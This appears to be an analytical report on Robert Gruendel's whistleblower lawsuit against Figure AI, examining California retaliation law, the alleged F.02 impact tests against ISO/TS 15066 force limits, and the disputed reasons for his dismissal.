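# The whistleblower lawsuit against Figure AI over injury risk from humanoid robots

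## The lawsuit, the two sides and the law

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported. He alleges that Figure fired him for warning its executives that the company's robots could badly injure people. A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for poor performance, and called his claims false. None of these claims had been tested at trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Figure's chief executive.

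Legally, this is an employment case. The court has to determine why Figure dismissed one engineer. It may do that without deciding how dangerous the robots were, so the lawsuit is poorly suited to answering that question.

### Figure AI and Robert Gruendel

Brett Adcock founded Figure in 2022. The company is based in San Jose, California, and builds general-purpose humanoids for factories, warehouses and homes. Most of the complaint's safety allegations concern Figure 02 (F.02), a model Figure tried out at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure 03 replaced it in October 2025, a month before Gruendel sued. The robots run on Helix, Figure's vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and spoken instructions into movement. Because the movements depend on what the cameras pick up, a safety engineer has a harder time listing in advance everything the robot might do than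 with a conventional factory robot, which mostly repeats a programmed path, often behind a fence.

In September 2025 Figure announced a funding round of more than $1 billion that valued the company at $39 billion. That was fifteen times its value in early 2024, according to Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could...* The valuation meant that Figure had a lot to lose from a reputation for dangerous robots, and that a dismissed employee with a grievance had a rich company to sue, but it doesn't show which side is right.

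Gruendel had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety and had been a principal engineer for safety and compliance at Amazon, according to the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, which summarises the complaint. His time at Figure was short:

- **August 2024:** Figure offers him a job. By his account, executives tell him that safety is a top priority.
- **7 October 2024:** He officially starts as principal robotic safety engineer, after a "soft start" in September.
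- **July 2025:** He runs impact tests on the F.02. At the end of the month he receives a favourable review and a raise.
- **2 September 2025:** Figure dismisses him, a few days after what he describes as his most detailed written warnings.
- **21 November 2025:** He files suit.

Most of these dates come from Gruendel's side. Company records should show whether he worked at Figure and when he left. The two sides disagree about what connects the events of July and August with his dismissal on 2 September.

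### The three claims

Gruendel brings three claims, which the French law firm DDG set out in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). All three rest on California law, which the federal judge will apply much as a state judge would.

**Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code** is the state's general whistleblower statute. It forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for disclosing information that the employee has reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of a statute or regulation. Such a report is called a protected disclosure. Gruendel therefore has to show that he made a protected disclosure, that Figure took action against him (a dismissal plainly counts), and that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal.

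Section 1102.5 protects internal reports, including those made to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Gruendel allegedly warned Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg. The section also protects disclosures that are part of an employee's job, so Figure cannot defend itself by arguing that it paid Gruendel to warn about hazards. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report is protected even if the recipient already knew about the violation. Without that ruling, Figure might have argued that Gruendel was telling executives things they had already heard.

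**Section 98.6 of the Labor Code** is a broader ban on retaliation. DDG describes it as protecting internal complaints about working conditions, which is a fair summary but looser than the statute. The section covers employees who assert rights that the state's Labor Commissioner enforces, and conduct protected by other listed provisions, including the chapter that contains section 1102.5. The same warning can therefore support claims under both sections. Gruendel has good reason to bring both, because section 98.6 contains a presumption in the employee's favour.

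**Wrongful termination in violation of public policy** comes from court decisions, beginning with *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980). California employers can normally dismiss people for any reason or none, but not for a reason that violates a fundamental public policy. The employee must find that policy in a constitution, a statute or a regulation issued under one. The policy must also benefit the public and have been well established at the time of the dismissal. The closest precedent for a safety engineer is probably *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), in which an inspector said his employer fired him for objecting to shipments of defective aircraft parts. The California Supreme Court let him rely on federal aviation-safety regulations. Gruendel's equivalent is California's requirement that employers provide a safe place to work.

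Gruendel is seeking lost wages and benefits, damages for harm to his reputation and career, statutory penalties, punitive damages, attorneys' fees and interest, according to DDG. Ngo adds that Gruendel has asked for a jury. The statutory penalties are small for a company of Figure's size, at most $10,000 per violation under each of the two Labor Code sections. Punitive damages could be much larger, but they require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Against a company, they also require that an officer, director or managing agent committed or approved the wrong, so it will matter a good deal who decided to dismiss Gruendel.

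Nothing on DDG's list would oblige Figure to redesign a robot, recall one or keep one out of a home.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof differs between the claims, and those differences may well decide the case.

Section 1102.6 sets out a two-step test for claims under section 1102.5. Gruendel must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that his protected disclosures were a *contributing factor* in the dismissal. They need not have been the main reason.

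If he succeeds, the burden of proof moves to Figure, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him for legitimate, independent reasons even if he had never given a warning. That standard is much higher than a preponderance of the evidence, and California juries hear it explained as "highly probable". Figure could not meet it just by showing that Gruendel's performance was poor or that a reasonable company might have let him go.

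Until 2022 some courts, particularly federal ones, applied a different three-step test to these cases, taken from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 discrimination case. The employee had to make a basic case, the employer had to offer a lawful reason for its action, and the employee then had to prove that this reason was a pretext that hid the real one. Many employees lost at this last step.

*Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) ended the use of the three-step test for section 1102.5 claims. Wallen Lawson worked for a paint manufacturer and alleged that his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong colours so that the company would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this, and PPG later fired him, citing poor performance. A federal trial judge applied the three-step test and ruled for PPG, finding that Lawson had not shown that the stated reason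 was a pretext. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court which test was right, and the court chose the one in section 1102.6. Under that test, an employee does not have to disprove the employer's stated reason, because a disclosure can contribute to a dismissal even if the employer also had a genuine reason for it.

Like the employer in *Lawson*, Figure says it fired Gruendel for poor performance. Before *Lawson*, Gruendel might have had to prove that this explanation was false. Now a jury could believe that Figure had real complaints about his work and still find for him. Evidence of pretext would help him a lot, but his section 1102.5 claim does not require it.

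Since January 2024, section 98.6 has given employees a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if the employer acts against them within 90 days of the protected activity. The law that added this presumption did not add one to section 1102.5, so an employee whose disclosure is protected by section 1102.5 benefits from it through the section 98.6 claim.

The 90-day window before 2 September 2025 opens on 4 June. The warnings that Gruendel says followed the July impact tests fall inside it, as do those of late August. His earliest complaints, from October 2024, and the plan for home use that he says he drew up early in 2025 came before it. Those earlier warnings may still be protected, but he would have to connect them to the dismissal with other evidence.

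The presumption's effect is less certain. California's Evidence Code recognises two kinds of presumption, and section 98.6 does not specify which it creates. The weaker kind only requires the other side to produce some evidence, after which it no longer applies. Figure could meet it with credible evidence of poor performance, and Gruendel would then probably have to prove pretext, since courts have generally kept the three-step test for section 98.6. The stronger kind shifts the burden of proof, so Figure would have to persuade the jury that the dismissal was not retaliation. The Evidence Code gives the stronger effect to presumptions that carry out a public policy. Protecting whistleblowers looks like such a policy, so Gruendel has an argument for the stronger kind, but the presumption may not be enough to win him the case.

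Neither the presumption nor section 1102.6 applies to the public-policy claim, so he must prove that his safety complaints were a *substantial motivating reason* for the dismissal, which is more than a contributing factor. The section 1102.5 claim is therefore probably the easiest of the three to prove.

### Winning without proving that the robots were unsafe

Section 1102.5 requires Gruendel to have had reasonable cause to believe, when he spoke up, that he was reporting a breach of the law. He does not have to show that a violation took place or that a Figure robot would have hurt somebody. He says his calculations put the F.02's force above the level needed to fracture a skull. If Figure's experts convinced the jury that those calculations were mistaken, he could still win, provided that a reasonable engineer with the same information would have believed he was reporting a breach. Courts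 take a similar approach to public-policy claims by whistleblowers.

I think the best opening for Figure's lawyers is the requirement that the belief be about a *violation of law*. Plenty of factory robots could kill a person, and employers use them lawfully by keeping people away from them. A warning that a robot is strong enough to break bones describes a hazard, which becomes a legal violation only when the employer fails in some duty about it.

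Gruendel's alleged warnings differ in how clearly they point to a broken law. He says he urged Figure to move its staff away from the robots, and that when he arrived he found "no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting systems, or risk-assessment processes", according to the complaint as quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. California requires nearly every employer to have a written injury-prevention programme, with procedures for identifying hazards and investigating accidents. If Gruendel told executives that Figure had no such procedures, he could plausibly have believed it was breaking that rule. He also says he warned that cutting back a safety plan after investors had seen it "could be interpreted as fraudulent", and fraud is illegal. His concerns about future robots in customers' homes may have been sensible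 engineering, but they look weaker as protected disclosures because it is less obvious what law a company breaks by planning a product it has not yet sold.

His experience could help or hurt him. A jury may be more willing to trust a specialist's sense that something was seriously wrong, but it may also expect a specialist to know what the rules require.

Even if the robots were as dangerous as Gruendel says, he would lose his section 1102.5 claim if Figure proved to the required standard that it would have dismissed him anyway.

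### The state of the case, and what a complaint can show

News coverage up to early December 2026 includes no report of an answer from Figure to the complaint, or of a counterclaim, motion, move to arbitration, settlement or trial date. Figure has very likely responded in some form, because under the federal rules a defendant normally has 21 days to respond after receiving the complaint, or 60 if it agrees to skip formal delivery. Reporters who cover the start of a lawsuit often ignore the filings that follow. It is unclear what Figure argued and whether the case is still heading for a jury.

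So the complaint is the main source for almost everything the public has heard about Gruendel's time at Figure. A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit, and it states the plaintiff's allegations without proving them. The plaintiff's lawyers choose what goes in and have no duty to include messages that make their client look bad. If Figure asks the judge to dismiss the case early, the judge will assume that the factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would support a legal claim. A ruling for Gruendel at that stage would therefore not mean that the judge believed him.

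A complaint still has some value as evidence. A lawyer who signs one in federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that the factual claims have support or are likely to have it once the two sides exchange documents, and a judge can penalise a lawyer who makes them up. Specific allegations are also riskier to make than vague ones. Gruendel's complaint gives dates and quotes workplace messages and a performance review. If those documents exist, Figure has copies and can show if the quotations are wrong or badly out of context. His interpretation of other people's motives is much harder to check and deserves less weight until somebody has testified under oath.

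Gizmodo, Bloomberg Law and DDG all described the same filing, so their agreement is good evidence of what Gruendel alleges but no evidence that it happened.

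## How hard the robot could hit: the impact tests and the refrigerator incident

Most of Gruendel's allegations are about what people at Figure said and wrote to each other. The impact tests should be easier to check, because such tests normally produce recorded measurements. The complaint alleges that he tested how hard an F.02 robot could hit in July 2025. According to Gizmodo, the complaint says the robot moved at "super-human speed" and generated a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Gruendel calculated that this was "more than twice the force necessary to fracture an adult human skull".

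The comparison with pain is better supported than the comparison with a skull fracture. In *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Landymore describes the pain comparison as a measurement and the fracture comparison as Gruendel's estimate. A sensor can record the force of a blow, but Gruendel needed a separate figure for the force that breaks a skull, and his estimate depends heavily on which figure he chose.

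DigiconAsia's *AI startup sued by whistleblower for alleged unsafe humanoid robots* (2025) dates the tests to 28 July, which fits the other accounts. According to Gizmodo, Gruendel heard about his raise the day after the tests, and *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* dates his favourable review to 29 July.

The public accounts don't cover which part of the robot struck the sensor, how many times, or whether Gruendel had programmed it to hit as hard as possible. Figure replied that the allegations are false, but it is unclear from this whether the company disputes the measurement, the fracture figure or both.

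### The refrigerator

The complaint, as quoted by Gizmodo, also alleges that a robot "malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing the employee" standing next to it. The punch left a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 mm) deep in the stainless-steel door.

Some later reports changed the details. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported a gash three-quarters of an inch deep and credited Futurism, but Landymore's Futurism article describes a gash a quarter of an inch deep, as do Gizmodo and Ngo. DigiconAsia dates the incident to July and reports that the robot's arm was inches from the employee's head. The Gizmodo passage doesn't mention a date or the employee's head, so both details need confirmation from the complaint or a witness.

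The depth of the gash doesn't reliably show how hard the robot hit the refrigerator. A refrigerator door is usually a thin steel sheet over foam, and a hard, narrow edge can cut into it with much less force than a flat palm would need. The incident matters more as evidence about control because, if the account is accurate, the robot made a violent movement that nobody wanted while a person was within reach. Even high readings in the impact tests could not have shown that.

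The refrigerator incident should also be fairly easy to check, because there was a witness and a damaged door, and the robot may have logged its own movements.

### How ISO/TS 15066 sets its limits

DigiconAsia links the "threshold of pain" to ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization. It limits the force and pressure of contact between people and collaborative robots, which share their workspace. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that the limits are based on people's sensitivity to pain. They are therefore well below the forces that break bones, and a robot can exceed them by a wide margin without causing a serious injury.

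The limits vary by body region. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a maximum force of 130 newtons (N) for the skull and forehead, 65 N for the face, and 140 N for the chest, hands and fingers. A force of 130 N is roughly the weight of a 13 kg object.

Each region also has a pressure limit, because the same force does more damage on a smaller area. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, pressure limits matter most for sharp edges on tools and workpieces, while force limits are usually more important for broad or padded surfaces.

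The specification also distinguishes clamping from brief impact. In the definitions that Certifico reproduces, *quasi-static* contact can trap a body part between the robot and something else, while *transient* contact leaves the body part free to recoil. For most of the body, the limit for a brief impact is double the limit for clamping. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives an example in which a robot may press with up to 280 N for the first half-second and 140 N after that.

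*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that the higher limits for brief contact do not apply to the skull, forehead or face. Under ISO/TS 15066, designers should also prevent contact with the head wherever reasonably practicable, so the 130 N limit is meant for contact they cannot reasonably prevent.

For other parts of the body, engineers can disagree about which limit applies. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) found that the specification defines clamping and brief impact inconsistently. If a robot briefly hits a hand resting on a table and then pulls back, the contact can be read as clamping or as a brief impact, for which the permitted force is twice as high.

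In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, and moved the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into it, according to The Robot Report. IBF Solutions says the contact limits are now in Part 2.

Neither document was written for household robots. ISO (2016) restricts the specification to industrial robots, though it adds that the principles can be useful elsewhere. Part 1 of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes service robots and household consumer products from its scope. The limits fit an F.02 in a factory better, although walking robots also need their own standards. Gruendel reasonably used the pain limits as a benchmark, but a robot that can exceed them twentyfold does not automatically break a rule.

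### Multiplying the limits by twenty

DigiconAsia reports that it takes 890 N to crack an adult skull. If so, "more than twice" that force means more than 1,780 N. Twenty times the forehead limit (2,600 N) exceeds that figure, but twenty times the face limit (1,300 N) falls short of it.

It is unclear whether the 890 N figure comes from the complaint. The passages that Gizmodo and Landymore quote give only the ratios, and DigiconAsia doesn't cite a source or specify a bone. The DigiconAsia article also gives Gruendel's start date at Figure as March 2025, while *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* gives October 2024, so the article's details need checking.

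The 890 N figure plausibly comes from early American experiments on human cadavers, because it equals 200 pounds of force, a round number in the units those researchers used. The best-known paper on these experiments is *Impact Tolerance of the Skull and Face* (1968) by Alan Nahum and colleagues, who struck heads with a flat impactor about one square inch in area. The minimum fracture forces usually cited from this research are roughly 900 N for the cheekbone, 2,000 N for the temple and 4,000 N for the forehead, though skulls vary greatly and many withstand much more. So 890 N looks like a figure for the cheekbone, and it is far too low for the forehead.

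The table shows four of the pain limits, each multiplied by twenty and then divided by these fracture forces. Gruendel's claim holds only if the resulting ratio is above 2.

| Pain limit | Limit × 20 | Ratio to cheekbone (890 N) | Ratio to temple (about 2,000 N) | Ratio to forehead (about 4,000 N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, 65 N | 1,300 N | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Skull and forehead, 130 N | 2,600 N | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
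| Chest, clamped, 140 N | 2,800 N | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| Chest, brief impact, 280 N | 5,600 N | 6.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The simplest reading is that Gruendel used the pain limit for the head and a fracture force for the cheekbone. A single blow of about 2,600 N would then fit both statements in the complaint. The cheekbone is anatomically part of the skull, but most people hearing of a fractured skull will picture the bone around the brain.

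For the temple, the claim holds only if he used a higher pain limit, such as the one for a brief impact to the chest. For the forehead, the blow would have to exceed 8,000 N, and the pain limit he used would have to be above 400 N. Only the doubled limits for the thighs and back are that high, and either would be an odd standard for a blow to the head.

Those interpretations assume that both ratios describe the same impact, but they may describe different ones. The multiple of the pain threshold could also refer to pressure, and then nobody could calculate the force without knowing the contact area.

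So "more than twice" is doubtful for anything except the cheekbone, but the underlying warning is better supported. A blow of 2,600 N is above the usual minimum for fracturing the temple, an injury that can be fatal. If Gruendel's measurement was sound and he compared it with the head's limit, an F.02 could fracture some people's skulls.

### What a peak force leaves out

Peak force alone does not determine how badly a blow would hurt someone. Contact area matters, because a metal knuckle concentrates a force that a padded forearm would spread out. Duration also matters. A study of pain thresholds by DGUV (2019), the German statutory accident insurers' association, started from the hypothesis that people tolerate more force when the contact is shorter. The test set-up affects the measurement too, because a sensor bolted to a bench cannot recoil as a free head does and will usually record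 a higher peak. The bench test is closer to the case of a head against a wall, which also has little room to recoil. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* calculates that the ISO method may underestimate the danger when the robot can trap a person.

Mass and speed determine the force in the first place. The ISO model treats the body part as a spring and assumes that all the energy of the collision goes into it. That gives

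F = v × √(μk)

where F is the peak force, v is the speed at which the robot and the body part meet, and k is the stiffness of the body part. The term μ is the *reduced mass*, which combines the robot's moving mass with that of the body part (1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body). For the head, the specification uses a stiffness of 150 N/mm and a mass of 4.4 kg.

If the moving part of the robot's arm behaves like a 3 kg mass (an assumption for illustration, not a number from Figure), the reduced mass is about 1.8 kg, and the arm reaches the 130 N limit at only 0.25 metres per second. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* reports a similar average, 0.283 metres per second, for skull contact in its examples.

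Force is proportional to speed in this model, so a force twenty times the limit requires twenty times the speed, or about 5 metres per second. That is fast for a robot near people, but a person can punch at that speed. The movement the complaint calls "super-human" may have been faster, the arm may have been lighter than 3 kg, or the complaint may have used the term loosely. The model is meant for light contact, so its results at these forces are rough.

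At 1 metre per second, about the speed of an unhurried reach, the same arm would hit with roughly 520 N, which is four times the head's pain limit but well below the 890 N figure. Almost any humanoid that works at a useful pace will exceed that pain limit if it hits someone's head. It matters much more whether the F.02 could reach 5 metres per second during ordinary work or only in a deliberate test.

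A blow that breaks no bone can still cause concussion or blind an eye, so a force below the fracture threshold isn't necessarily safe.

### From hazard to risk

A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, and *risk* combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. The impact tests provide information about severity but not likelihood.

According to *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), the standards say an employer can either prevent collisions or keep their force and pressure below the limits. Gruendel alleges that Figure had done neither. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports his claim that employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency-stop controls. An emergency stop (E-stop) immediately brings a machine to a safe state when someone triggers it.

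Even a good E-stop would not prevent a sudden punch, because an arm moving at 5 metres per second covers a metre in a fifth of a second, about as long as a person takes to react. The button can prevent further blows, but softening the first requires a limit on the robot's speed or force that applies whatever movement Helix commands.

To estimate the likelihood of a collision under a learned controller such as Helix, engineers have to record how many hours the robots spend near people, how often a limb comes within reach of someone, and how fast it is moving. They have to keep recording this because a software update can change the likelihood.

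The complaint gives incidents but not the number of hours the robots worked beside people. Besides the refrigerator incident, *'Skull-Cracking Force'* describes a robot coming within two feet of kicking a person in the head. If those were the only two such events and they happened in 1,000 hours of work beside people, an employee who spent 1,800 hours a year near a robot could expect three or four a year. Over 100,000 hours, the rate would be about one every 28 years. The allegations are consistent with either rate, but a sensible company would respond to the two very differently.

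Figure has a longer record from the BMW plant. Landymore notes that Figure announced its F.02 robots had completed an 11-month deployment there and had supposedly helped produce more than 30,000 cars. A collision rate can't be calculated from that record either without knowing how often people came within reach of the robots.

Gruendel could justify a warning without knowing how often the robot would hit someone. When a machine might fracture a skull and nobody knows how often it swings near people, engineers usually move people farther away until they know the risk. Gruendel says he asked for this and that executives largely ignored him.

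### The retirement of the F.02

Repeating the tests has become harder. Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026), dated 30 September, announced that most of the F.02 fleet was gone and that "just a few" robots remained in storage at the company's headquarters. The company had trained some of the robots to jump into molten steel at a foundry in Imatra, Finland, and filmed the result with Arnold Schwarzenegger.

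Figure said its Figure 03 fleet was growing, so the older robots it scrapped were no longer worth maintaining. It also said it wanted to protect the proprietary hardware inside them and expected taking each one apart to delay the next model. Companies routinely scrap old prototypes, and nothing public suggests that Figure disposed of anything it had a duty to keep for the lawsuit.

An expert may be able to measure the F.02's impact force with just one of the stored robots. It would have to be in working order, and its arms, coverings and software would have to match those of July 2025, because a difference in any of these could change the result. Tests on a Figure 03 would be more useful to people who work near Figure's current robots, but they would not show whether Gruendel's measurements were right.

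For the lawsuit, the original sensor readings and his calculations are more valuable than a new test. They should show which pain limit and fracture force he used, and therefore how reasonable his belief was at the time. Evidence of how likely a collision was would come from operating logs and witnesses, so it does not depend on the robots still existing.

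## The alleged warnings, the dismissal and Figure's denial

The lawsuit depends more on whom Gruendel warned about how hard the F.02 could hit, and what they did next, than on the force itself. He says Figure's executives welcomed his advice when he joined in October 2024 but had mostly stopped listening by the following August. Figure has publicly confirmed little of this beyond his dismissal.

### From approval to silence

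Gruendel says he found in his first week that safety procedures were missing. According to Gizmodo, he also claims that the only other person responsible for worker safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. These gaps don't by themselves show bad faith, since Figure was about two years old and had just hired a safety specialist.

Gruendel wrote a safety roadmap listing the safety features, tests and certifications that each generation of robot would need. It covered the F.02 and two successors, the F.03 and F.04, according to *The Perils of Accelerationism* from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. ChatGPT wrote that summary from the complaint, so details found only there need checking against the filing. Gruendel acknowledges that Adcock and Edelberg approved the roadmap, which makes it harder to argue that they never cared about safety.

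Figure executives Adcock and Edelberg allegedly "expressed a dislike of written product requirements". Gruendel says he told them that this was abnormal in machinery safety and that it concerned him. A written requirement might specify how quickly an arm must stop once a person comes within reach. Engineers can test a robot against that requirement and record a pass or a fail. Without one, they have no agreed standard for judging whether the robot is safe enough. Young hardware companies often avoid detailed specifications because their designs change quickly, so Adcock and Edelberg could have disliked written requirements without being careless about injuries.

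A remark that Gruendel attributes to Figure's vice president of commercial would be more damaging. The vice president allegedly said the company would ignore Gruendel's safety mandates because Adcock "would shoot us if we did it". Gruendel's lawyers can ask the vice president under oath whether the conversation took place and whether the remark was a joke.

Early in 2025 Adcock announced that Figure was speeding up its move into homes, and he allegedly asked Gruendel "what it would take to put Figure robots in the home". Gruendel worried about the robot's strength and the unpredictability of the AI controlling it. A fence can protect people in a factory whatever the AI does, but in a home, with children, pets and furniture that gets moved, the robot has to notice people itself. According to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, Gruendel's second roadmap, for home use, therefore recommended that the robot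 detect people, distinguish them from objects, and slow down or stop near them.

Gruendel says he published this roadmap inside the company and held a meeting about it, which Adcock did not attend. He says he then sent Adcock a shorter version and got no reply. Emails and calendar entries could confirm each step. Only Adcock can explain why he missed the meeting, and he may have been busy rather than opposed to the roadmap.

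### After the impact tests

Gruendel's warnings became more urgent after the tests of 28 July. He says he told Adcock on Slack that the robot could inflict "severe permanent injury on humans". When Adcock didn't answer, Gruendel told Edelberg that Figure needed to take "immediate action to distance personnel from the robots".

He was also worried about near misses, events that could have injured someone but did not. Employees were bringing safety concerns directly to him, according to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, and Figure allegedly had no system for tracking near misses. The risk assessment Figure had approved for home use also left out the new impact measurements.

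The missing tracking system could hurt Gruendel's case as well as help it. He had been in charge of product safety for almost ten months, and Figure could argue that it had hired him to build one. He would presumably answer that executives denied him the authority or staff to do so. His job description, budget requests and any draft procedures he circulated would show who was responsible for the delay.

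Gruendel then focused on the emergency stop (E-stop). According to Gizmodo, Figure supported an effort to add a stop button to the robots' workplace, then more or less abandoned it. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* and DDG both refer instead to certification of the E-stop, which includes checking that it still works when a component fails. An uncertified E-stop may work every time someone presses it, but employees have less reason to rely on it. If Figure dropped only the certification, its robots may still have had a working button.

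Figure may have dropped the certification project in August because Figure 03 was only weeks away and it saw little point in paying to certify the outgoing F.02. Emergency stops are also hard to design for walking robots, because a humanoid that loses power can fall on the person the stop is meant to protect, and competent engineers can disagree about the best design. But employees were still working near the F.02, and the timing would not explain the decision if the project also covered Figure 03. Correspondence with the certifier should show which robots the project covered, who cancelled it and why.

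Gruendel also alleges that Figure removed a physical safety feature because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic". According to DDG, the safety team had not approved the change. None of the published accounts identifies the feature, so it is hard to know whether its removal was as serious as uncovering a joint that can crush fingers or as minor as losing a spare warning light might be. Figure's design-change records should show which part was removed and who approved it.

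Gruendel says his authority in the company declined from mid-August. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As mentions that the weekly safety meetings became less frequent. Figure dismissed him on 2 September. By his account, the executive who gave him the news had also told him about his raise five weeks earlier.

### The plan shown to investors

Apart from his claims about employee safety, Gruendel alleges that Figure presented a safety roadmap to two prospective investors, who liked it, and that executives later cut it back. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* attributes the cuts to Edelberg. According to Ngo, Gruendel alleges that the plan was "gutted" the same month the funding round closed. He warned the company's leaders that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

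Whether that warning was justified depends partly on whether Figure cut the roadmap before or after the investors paid. A roadmap describes a company's plans, which it is generally free to change. If Figure cut the roadmap after the investors had paid, anyone alleging fraud would probably have to show that executives already meant to abandon it when they presented it. The case for deception would be much stronger if Figure cut it before taking the money and didn't tell the investors.

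The public dates don't settle this. Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September and announced the funding round on 16 September. He says he objected to the cuts while he still worked there, which would put them no later than 2 September. If the round closed in September, the cuts and his objection must both have happened on 1 or 2 September, and the first was the Labor Day holiday.

More likely, the round closed in August and Figure announced it a few weeks later, as companies often do. In that case, the closing and the cuts came before the dismissal and the announcement came after it. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* places the cuts after the closing, but "the same month" is consistent with either order. The share-purchase agreements would date the closing (a large round can have several), and the roadmap's edit history would date the cuts.

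*‘Skull-Cracking Force’* also reports that the complaint accuses executives of defrauding investors. That accusation is stronger than the warning Gizmodo quotes. None of Gruendel's three claims is for securities fraud, which would normally be for the people who bought the shares or a regulator to pursue. The coverage of the lawsuit mentions no investor complaining of being misled. The two investors could testify about what Figure showed them, whether it influenced their decision and whether anybody told them about the cuts.

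The allegation helps Gruendel mainly by suggesting a motive for firing him. An engineer who writes, around the time of a billion-dollar funding round, that the company may have deceived its investors gives executives more to fear than one who keeps asking for more safety testing. When he gave that warning and who read it could therefore matter more to the jury than whether anyone was actually deceived.

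### Figure's reply and its two explanations

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel was "terminated for poor performance" and that his allegations are "falsehoods that Figure ...". Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls* also reported that the company denied wrongdoing. In its published reply, Figure doesn't specify which allegations are false or what was wrong with Gruendel's work. Coverage of the lawsuit from November and early December 2025 contains no fuller explanation from the company. Companies facing a lawsuit often say as little as possible, so the lack of detail isn't evidence against Figure.

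Gruendel says Figure gave him a different reason on the day. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* quotes it as a "change in business direction".

When an employer changes its explanation for a firing, courts often treat the change as evidence of pretext. The change is weaker evidence when both explanations could be true, as they could here. Managers sometimes give a vague reason to avoid an argument or spare the employee's feelings, and the company gives the blunter one only after the employee sues.

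Still, a "change in business direction" is an odd reason to dismiss a head of product safety. The main change Figure had announced in 2025 was a move towards homes, where that role would seem more necessary than before. Perhaps the company wanted a safety expert with experience of consumer products, but it has not publicly said so.

Whether Figure replaced Gruendel would help explain why it dismissed him. If it quickly hired another head of product safety, the problem was probably his work or his warnings. If it left the post empty, the change of direction becomes a more believable reason and poor performance a less believable one. The dismissal letter, notes from the meeting and Figure's hiring records should narrow down the possible reasons.

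### Praise in July, dismissal in September

The review and raise are probably Gruendel's best evidence against the claim that he performed poorly. Figure's vice president of growth allegedly praised his "continued growth and impact", his "consistent effort" and his "positive mindset", and told him his pay would rise by $10,000 a year. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As mentions a 5.2% bonus increase, which may be the same raise, because $10,000 would be 5.2% of a salary of about $192,000.

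The generic praise and ordinary raise of about 5% don't show that anyone had carefully assessed his safety work. But companies don't usually give raises to senior employees they consider to be failing. Figure therefore has to point to something that went wrong in the next five weeks, or to earlier problems that the review left out. Written criticism from before the tests would help its case a great deal. If the criticism first appears in late August, it would look more like preparation for a dismissal.

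The review came the day after the impact tests, so Figure had probably decided on the raise before Gruendel sent the warnings that followed the tests. That timing helps his case, because those warnings are an obvious change between the praise and the dismissal. But the review came too early to show how he behaved in August, when he may have missed deadlines or fallen out with colleagues. Members of the safety team, the vice president of growth and Edelberg could testify about that.

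Figure can also use the raise to argue that its executives did not punish every safety warning. Gruendel says he had been raising concerns since his first week, yet the company kept him for almost eleven months and increased his pay. He would probably answer that his later warnings were more threatening because he put them in writing, supported them with measurements and raised the possibility of fraud.

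Bloomberg Law reports his claim that Figure fired him abruptly, days after he raised concerns with executives. The timing is suspicious, but it would be stronger evidence of retaliation if he had complained only once. An engineer who sends warnings throughout the year will have sent one recently whenever the company fires him. He may also have written his most detailed warnings because he saw his authority slipping and expected to lose his job.

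The date Figure decided to dismiss him matters more than the date it told him. If executives decided in mid-August, the warnings of late August cannot have caused the dismissal, although the Slack message about severe injuries still could have. Messages between Adcock, Edelberg, the vice president of growth and the personnel department should show the date of the decision, and the earliest draft of the dismissal papers might too.

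### What Gruendel's selection may leave out

Figure's lawyers will look for messages that the complaint doesn't quote. An executive who didn't reply to a message on Slack may have answered it in person or asked someone else to deal with it. The complete message threads would help, as would any record of whether Figure moved people away from the robots after Gruendel asked it to. If Figure moved them within days, his claim that executives ignored him would look much weaker.

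Figure's lawyers may also cite a LinkedIn post Gruendel wrote on 30 June 2025, four weeks before the impact tests. In the post, which *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* quotes, he praised the company's "safety-forward approach to product development" and wrote that it "consistently prioritizes the highest risks". By then, according to his complaint, Adcock and Edelberg had objected to written requirements and Adcock had ignored the home roadmap.

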